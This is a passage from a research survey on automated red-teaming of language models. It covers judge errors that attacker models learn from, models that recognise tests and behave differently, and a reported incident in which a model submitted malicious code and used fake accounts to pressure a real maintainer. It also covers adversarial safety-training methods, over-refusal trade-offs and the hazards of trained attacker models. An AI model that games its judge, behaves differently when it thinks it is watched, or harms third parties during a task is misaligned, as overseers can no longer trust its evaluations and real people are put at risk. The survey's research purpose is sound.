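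F1 also depends on how common toxic text is in the test data. Suppose a classifier catches 64% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If half the texts are toxic, its F1 is 0.74. If only 5% are toxic, its F1 falls to 0.36, because most of the flagged texts are false alarms. The 0.475 and the 0.58 come from different collections, so the gap between them isn't evidence that Perspective did better on one kind of conversation than on the other.

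Comparing 0.475 with 0.783 is fairer because both classifiers labelled the same messages, but it still favours the specialised classifier, which was trained on data from the same source. Perspective reads each message without the conversation around it, but this probably explains little of the gap, since the other two classifiers' F1 rose by only about 0.02 when they could read the earlier messages.

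The choice of classifier changed how serious some of the debate results looked. According to the researchers' own classifier, the neutral davinci agent's average toxicity more than tripled when it debated a harmful agent. Perspective's average score for the same answers rose only from 0.075 to 0.106. A study that used only Perspective, with the usual threshold of 0.5, might have reported no problem.

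### When a loop optimises against its own judge

A judge's errors distort the measurement more when its verdict also controls the loop. Suppose a judge wrongly reports success for 1% of harmless replies, and the test stops at the first reported success. If the errors are independent, a target model that never does anything harmful will still be recorded as failing on about 10% of goals after 10 replies and about 39% after 50. A larger budget therefore gives the attacker more chances to trigger a judge error as well as a real failure.

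Training the attacker on the verdicts can make this worse. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, examined such a loop at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The target was a financial assistant with guardrails, which are filters that check requests and replies against the bank's policies. In each round, an attacker model wrote 12 messages for each of four goals. For many of the goals, a judge model then gave each reply a compliance score c from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.25 counted as a broken policy. The attacker's reward was r = 1 − c, and its learning signal was

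(r − μ) / (σ + 0.1)

This is nearly the signal Huang and colleagues used, with the mean μ and standard deviation σ taken over the 12 messages for the same goal.

In an invented example, a judge scores twelve safe replies for compliance. It gives eleven of them 0.9 and mistakenly gives the other 0.1. The attacker message that drew the misjudged reply gets a learning signal of about +2.3, and the others get about −0.2 each. The attacker's weights then shift toward that message, and the next round will contain more like it.

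Liu and colleagues found real errors of this kind. They picked out 274 cases in which the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had reported a broken policy but had given reasons suggesting that something else had gone wrong. One researcher read them all and concluded that none had achieved the goal. In their made-up example, the goal is a cake recipe and the reply instead contains a person's contact details, which may be a genuine failure but not the one being tested.

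False successes can also come from the attacker's side. In one task, a filter had to detect a particular piece of personal data. If the attacker left the data out of a message, the filter was right not to flag it, but the result looked like a miss. The loop therefore needs to check that each message contains the data before counting a success. In a test of such checks, an earlier language-model checker wrongly found the data in 13.5% of cases where it was missing, while Opus 4.8 did so in 3%.

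When a second judge is used to check the first, agreement between them is easy to overrate. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Laya, on Opus's verdicts, which raised its agreement with Opus from 52.7% to 92.3%. The published precision and recall imply that Opus found a broken policy in only about 21% of the test replies, so a judge that never reported one would have agreed with it about 79% of the time. Laya also learned from Opus's mistaken verdicts.

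Another model, Jev, rejected 223 (81%) of the 274 false successes. It also rejected about a third of all the broken policies that Opus had reported, so some of the 81% reflects its general strictness. The gap between the two rates still suggests that Jev detects many of Opus's errors.

The study shows that a red-teaming loop can reward failures that never happened, so a separate judge or a person needs to check the final results. The same applies to rewriting loops like CRITIC's. The 274 cases don't show how common such errors are, because the researchers looked for suspicious ones, and the study doesn't establish that the attacker had learned to exploit the judge.

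### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfect judge would measure only how the model behaved in the test, and the model may behave differently elsewhere. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment evaluation results.

The direction of the error is hard to predict. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI researchers compared six models' behavior in a safety test, which measured whether they respected warnings, with their behavior in similar real coding work. The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 24% of the real ones. The models behaved worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

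The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, perhaps because they mistook the warnings for such instructions. The researchers matched the test cases to real ones only approximately, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

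A model can also wrongly conclude that it is in a simulation. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test (AISI, 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). No harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

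Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Discarding every such run, on the grounds that the model would have behaved differently if it had believed the stakes were real, could have excluded an attack on a real person.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a lower attack rate could come from improved training or from recognition of the test, and the rate alone can't show which. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explains why newer models behaved better (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious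 Code*, 2026).

As with Petri, counts of how often a model recognises a test include only the recognition it writes down. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. More realistic tests should help. OpenAI researchers report in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* that models suspected a test about as rarely in simulations of real use as in real use itself. But a simulation that convinces one generation of models may not convince the next, which can be better at noticing inconsistent tool results.

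### What should a study report?

Papers should report the full interaction budget alongside any success rate. Rates at several smaller budgets are more useful than a single rate at the maximum, because they let other teams compare results at a budget they can match. Papers should also report the number of goals, because 25% of 20 goals is much weaker evidence than 25% of 2,000. When two methods use the same goals, publishing the result for each goal lets readers check whether one method found failures that the other missed.

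The judge's name isn't enough. Other researchers need its exact version, its instructions and the threshold it used, as well as its error rates on a sample of replies that people have checked. Both kinds of error matter. If t is the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly counts, then

reported rate = t × s + (1 − t) × f

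and therefore

t = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a study reports an attack success rate of 30%, and its judge recognises 90% of real successes. If the judge wrongly counts 5% of harmless replies as successes, the true rate is about 29%. If it wrongly counts 20%, the true rate is about 14%. The sample of replies labelled by people has to include some that the judge passed as harmless, since checking only the reported successes can't reveal the ones the judge missed. The correction works only if the sample comes from the same attack, because an attacker that has trained against the judge will produce more of the cases that the judge gets wrong.

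Technical failures need to be counted separately. Liu and colleagues track empty replies and unreadable verdicts this way and exclude them from training, so that a crashed filter doesn't count as a successful attack.

For toxicity, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the date of scoring and, where possible, the models' outputs. They also recommend rescoring earlier methods' outputs instead of copying old figures. After Perspective closes, rescoring will require using a fixed version of a classifier with downloadable weights on both the old and new outputs. If an earlier study's outputs were never released, nobody will be able to make the comparison.

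A study of a recent model should also report the share of conversations in which the model mentioned being tested, and give the results with and without those conversations. If the results differ, the model's recognition of the test may have affected the outcome.

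## Does training on the failures found make a model safer?

Training on the failures that red-teaming finds usually makes a model much safer against the attacks used in training and somewhat safer against others. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 3 to 65 billion parameters. The measured benefit depends heavily on which attacker researchers use in the final test and how many interactions they allow it.

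### How MART works

MART is the early template for this kind of training. Ge and colleagues trained LLaMA, a Meta model with 65 billion parameters, on about 3,850 ordinary instructions and answers, then used one copy as the target and another as the attacker. They also wrote about 2,400 harmful seed prompts, using roughly 1,700 for training and the rest for testing. In each of four rounds, they used safety and helpfulness scores, both from 0 to 1, to select prompts for retraining the attacker and answers for retraining the target. The attacker read a prompt that had worked in the previous round (or a seed prompt at the start) and wrote similar ones. Each new prompt that drew an unsafe answer became a training example for the attacker, paired with the older prompt that led to it.

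The helpfulness score keeps blunt refusals out of the training data. In one published example, one such refusal scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so the software left it out. The best cut-offs were 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness.

This selection also means the target seldom trains on the prompts that drew unsafe answers from it. Such a prompt has no safe answer for the target to learn from, so it is useful only for training the attacker to write new prompts. Ge and colleagues eased this limit in the first round by adding a safety instruction to the prompts, which produced more acceptable answers. In the last round, they sampled several answers per prompt.

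The table gives the percentage of answers that the safety reward model classified as violations.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic's red-teaming data | 26.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 84.7%, is the drop from 31.4% to 4.8%. It probably overstates the improvement, because the reward model that produced these figures also selected the training data. On the same prompts, human raters found a drop of a little over half, from 17.2% to 8.0%. On Anthropic's prompts, which MART hadn't used in training, they found a drop from 12.1% to 4.9%.

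Helpfulness was fairly stable. It fell by 3% to 4% between the first and fourth rounds on the researchers' own questions and barely changed on AlpacaEval, a public set of everyday requests.

The attacker kept pace with the target for two rounds and then fell behind. Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because so few attacks still worked that it was difficult to collect enough training data. The target may still have had weaknesses, since the attacker wrote variations on prompts that had worked before and could easily miss other kinds of failure. Ge and colleagues suspected that further progress would need other attack methods or human testers.

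### Training on whole conversations

In MTSA, Guo and colleagues extended the method from single messages to conversations of up to five turns. Because an early reply can set up a later failure, they judged each reply by how the conversation ended:

1. The attacker and the target hold a conversation.
2. At a harmful turn, the researchers obtain a second version of the target's reply. In the first cycle, a safety instruction helps the model write it.
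3. The software continues the conversation separately from each version.
4. A reward model scores how each conversation ends, for both safety and helpfulness.
5. The target learns to favour the reply that led to the better ending.

The last step minimises

L = {(1/η) × [log(π_new(r | s) / π_old(r | s)) − log(π_new(r′ | s) / π_old(r′ | s))] − [R − R′]}²

Here s is the conversation so far, r and r′ are the two replies, and R and R′ are the rewards for how their conversations ended. π_old and π_new are the target before and after the update, and η controls how far one update can move it. In an invented example with η = 1, the first reply's conversation ends with a reward of 0.2 and the second's with 0.9. The loss is zero when the ratio of the first reply's probability to the second's has fallen to exp(−0.7) times its old value, or about half. A single ending gives a noisy estimate of the reward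 a reply leads to, but using it avoids training a separate model to predict that reward.

The table shows results for Zephyr-7B after three cycles, compared with Guo and colleagues' own run of MART. BeaverTails contains single messages and CoSafe contains conversations. The over-refusal score comes from XSTest, a set of harmless questions written to look dangerous.

| Model | Success of MTSA's attacker | Unsafe on BeaverTails | Unsafe on CoSafe | AlpacaEval (higher is better) | Over-refusal |
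|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.5% | 24.5% | 41.2% | 78.4 | 0.283 |
| MART | 48.5% | 15.5% | 26.8% | 74.8 | 0.255 |
| MTSA | 23.5% | 11.5% | 18.8% | 77.5 | 0.231 |

MTSA has an advantage in the first column because its target was trained against earlier versions of the same attacker. It also did better on the other two safety tests, including the single-message test, and lost less helpfulness. Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern.

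It is unclear from the MTSA paper whether the method made the model refuse more harmless requests. The paper's table shows a decrease in over-refusal, but its text reports a 5.62% increase.

### Ready-made training conversations

A developer can also train a model on conversations produced by someone else's attack system. In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used their attack system to generate 30,000 conversations about 10,000 harmful goals. Where an attack had succeeded, they replaced the harmful reply with a refusal. They then trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on general instruction data alone, a second on the same data mixed with 14,000 of these conversations, and a third on the same data mixed with an older collection called SafeMTData.

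The table gives attack success rates in percent. ActorAttack is the attack method behind SafeMTData.

| Safety data | X-Teaming | X-Teaming, larger budget | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | Not reported | 44.0 |
| SafeMTData | 49.1 | 93.7 | 8.9 |
| X-Teaming's conversations | 22.6 | 52.2 | 18.9 |

Each dataset protected best against the attack that had produced it. SafeMTData nearly stopped ActorAttack but left the model vulnerable to X-Teaming. The new conversations gave better average protection against the two attacks, possibly because they are more varied. However, half of that average comes from X-Teaming, the attack that produced them.

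The two X-Teaming columns come from different parts of the paper. In the results table, the trained models faced up to 50 attack plans per goal, while the model without safety data apparently faced fewer. This difference in budget could explain why SafeMTData seems to make the model less safe (93.7% against 80.5%). The larger budget also more than doubled the success rate against the model trained on X-Teaming's own data, so 22.6% understates what a persistent attacker could achieve.

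Rahman and colleagues report that the training preserved general abilities. This holds for Llama, but Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a school arithmetic test fell from 70% to 63% with the new data and to 33% with SafeMTData.

### Why a model might learn to refuse everything

Refusing is the easiest way to resist attacks, so training that rewards only safety can produce a useless model. To address this, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained the target model on an equal mix of harmful and harmless requests. They used reinforcement learning to co-train the target and an attacker, updating each for ten steps while the other stayed fixed.

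A judge model rates each reply from 0 to 10 on how well it does what was asked (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The target's rewards are

harmful request: 1 − a × (c + d) / 200

harmless request: a × d / 100

A refusal has a = 0, so it earns 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. If training contained only harmful requests, a model that refused everything would earn the highest possible reward every time. With the mixture, it averages 0.5. If a good answer to a harmless request gets a = 9 and d = 8, it earns 0.72, and a model that refuses only the harmful half averages 0.86. (The actual learning signal compares replies to the same request, but it favours the same behaviour.)

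The formula for harmful requests may still discourage useful safe replies. Detail lowers the target's score even when the content is harmless, so a reply with a = 5, c = 0 and d = 8 scores 0.8, less than a plain refusal.

Bullwinkel and colleagues co-trained Qwen2.5-7B against attackers of two sizes, using single-message attacks. The table compares their results with published figures for two other methods. Self-RedTeam uses one model as both attacker and defender, while AdvGame trains two separate models on pairs of better and worse outputs. The first three numeric columns give attack success rates, and the last two give the share of harmless requests refused, all in percent.

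| Target model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildJailbreak, harmless | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 1.6 | 17.2 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 18.8 |
| Co-trained, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Co-trained, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 11.2 | 6.4 |

AdvGame produced the safest model overall but refused almost a fifth of the harmless XSTest questions, which resemble harmful ones. The new method refused far fewer of them. However, training against the larger attacker raised refusals of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, which also resemble harmful ones, from 0.8% to 11.2%. The reward for helpfulness therefore limited over-refusal but did not prevent it.

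The target became safer when it faced a stronger attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that if the attacker and target both start untrained, the target soon dominates because weak attacks are easy to refuse, so they trained the attacker alone first. Skipping that stage raised the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 21.8% to 32.1%, but the three runs varied so widely that the size of the effect is uncertain.

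### Do the attacks become narrower?

An attacker model that learns only from successful attacks tends to repeat the same kinds of attack, as experiments with Gopher showed in 2022. The target model is then trained on fewer kinds of failure, which limits what it can learn.

An attacker can quickly come to rely on one approach, as a simplified example shows. Suppose it uses two approaches equally often, one succeeding 60% of the time and the other 40%. If each update changes their shares in proportion to their success rates, the better approach accounts for 88% of attacks after five updates. The other still succeeds 40% of the time, but the attacker uses it in only 12% of attacks.

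Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing in three co-training runs. The attacker was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the target was Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini. Each round updated the attacker twice and the target once. The attacker's only reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure.

To measure diversity, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 goals. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, represented each attack. For each goal b, the software calculated d_b, the average distance between pairs of attacks. Attack Diversity Retention after u updates is

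ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

where each sum runs over the goals and d_b(0) comes from the untrained attacker. Suppose there are two goals, with distances that fall from 0.30 to 0.15 and from 0.20 to 0.16. The result is 0.31 / 0.50 = 0.62, which means the attacks have lost 38% of their spread.

In the table, success is the percentage of goals for which the first attack worked.

| Round | Diversity, run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Success, run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
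|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 42 | 4 | 35 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 92 | 38 | 58 |
| 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 85 | 58 | 77 |

Over 12 rounds, the attacker's success rate rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, while diversity fell to about 62% of its starting value. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the drop in diversity.

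The exact size of the loss is uncertain. Tava decided to end the experiment, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that diversity was clearly below the chosen threshold of 0.75 in every run. Diversity had fluctuated before then, so stopping at a low point may exaggerate the decline. The attacks also grew longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was smaller, with diversity at 0.68 to 0.72.

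The measure doesn't directly show how many different strategies remain. Software sorted the successful attacks into seven types, and the most common type grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% at the end. But in the third run, diversity fell just as much even though no type made up more than about a third of the final successes, probably because attacks of the same type had become more alike in wording.

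The success rates in the table are for attacks on the original target, before any safety training. Against the current version of the target, the typical success rate also rose, from about 4% in the first updates to about 40% in the last. The attacker therefore improved faster than the target, the opposite of what happened in MART. The experiment did not include a run with a fixed target, so it can't show whether co-training caused the narrowing or training the attacker alone would have done the same.

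Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to prevent narrowing by rewarding the attacker for less predictable word choices. This raised a similar diversity measure from 0.30 to 0.34 but lowered attack success from 84% to 73%. A stronger version made the text incoherent. A second technique, which balances the training signal between tokens, had almost no effect. When they read the attacks, they found new phrasing but mostly the same strategies. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly or adding varied attacks from other sources.

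### Can several attackers prevent narrowing?

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, had already proposed keeping a population of attackers and targets instead of one of each. Their method, GRTS, works like this:

1. It starts with one attacker and one target.
2. A new attacker trains against a mixture of all the targets so far. Its reward combines the toxicity of the replies with a bonus for differing from earlier attackers.
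3. A new target trains against a mixture of all the attackers.
4. Both new models join their populations, and the software scores how each attacker does against each target.
5. From these scores it calculates how often to use each model in the next mixtures, and the process repeats.

Older models stay in the population, so a target must still resist earlier attacks. The aim is an approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain much by changing only its own strategy.

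Ma and colleagues used models with 3 billion parameters and dialogues of three turns. During training, the success rate of first messages from a prepared set fell from 52% to 1%, and the rate for later turns ended at about 10%. Attackers from the population also stayed more varied than one trained against a single fixed target. Ma and colleagues measured variety by counting shared word sequences, so their variety figures aren't comparable with Tava's.

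The results support using a population but don't isolate its effect, because GRTS also rewards the attackers for variety. The proof of its mathematical guarantee requires the bonus for variety to shrink toward zero. The equilibrium is also defined by the toxicity model's scores, so the guarantee doesn't cover failures that this model doesn't detect. Keeping and training many models requires far more computing resources than training two, and the experiment doesn't show whether the method remains practical for large models.

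### Do the gains carry over to unfamiliar attackers?

The gains partly carry over to other attacks. MTSA lowered the success rates of two conversational attacks that it hadn't used in training, from 43.5% to 12.5% and from 57.5% to 19.5%. Training on X-Teaming's data lowered ActorAttack's success rate from 44.0% to 18.9%. The weakest result comes from Bullwinkel and colleagues' test on DAN, a collection of attacks that people had shared online, where the success rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. On HarmBench, it fell by three quarters. They suspect that the difference arises because their attacker produced a narrow range of attacks. That is plausible, but AdvGame also used co-training and did much better on DAN, so co-training doesn't always leave this gap.

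These tests all use attack methods that existed before the target model finished training. A real attacker can study the finished model and adapt to it, so a stricter test would train a new attacker against that model.

Ma and colleagues came closest to this by pairing models from separate training runs. A target trained against one fixed attacker resisted that attacker easily, with an average toxicity score of −9.65, where anything above zero is harmful. But the same kind of target scored +7.43 against attackers from the GRTS population, so its apparent safety had depended on its opponent. Targets from the population did better against an unfamiliar attacker, scoring −6.90, but that attacker was trained against a single fixed target, so it was probably easier to resist.

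### The trained attacker as a hazard

A trained attacker is dangerous because it can work on models it wasn't trained against. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to attack GPT-4.1 through conversation. It succeeded on 82% to 93% of goals against three other companies' open models. Against GPT-4.1, training raised its success rate from about 60% to about 90%. Attackers that had only had their safety training removed reached 55% at most, so a trained attacker is more useful to a malicious user than an ordinary uncensored model.

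Researchers handle this risk differently. Guo and colleagues published their attacker and its conversations, and promised steps to limit misuse. Rahman and colleagues released their attack system and data to users who agree to use them only for research and defence. They argue that determined attackers would find the same weaknesses anyway, and that developers need the data to fix them. This argument is stronger for the training conversations than for the attack system, because the conversations end in refusals and can directly improve a model. However, they still contain the attacking messages. Terms of use offer little protection once someone has copied the files.

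Tava was stricter and kept the attacks, the replies and the trained weights private. The experiment used no live products or outside models, and left chemical and biological goals out of one of its two test sets. The computers could connect only to approved addresses, and a switch could stop the programs at their next checkpoint. These precautions reduce the risk of a leak, but keeping the attacks private also prevents other researchers from checking how varied they were.
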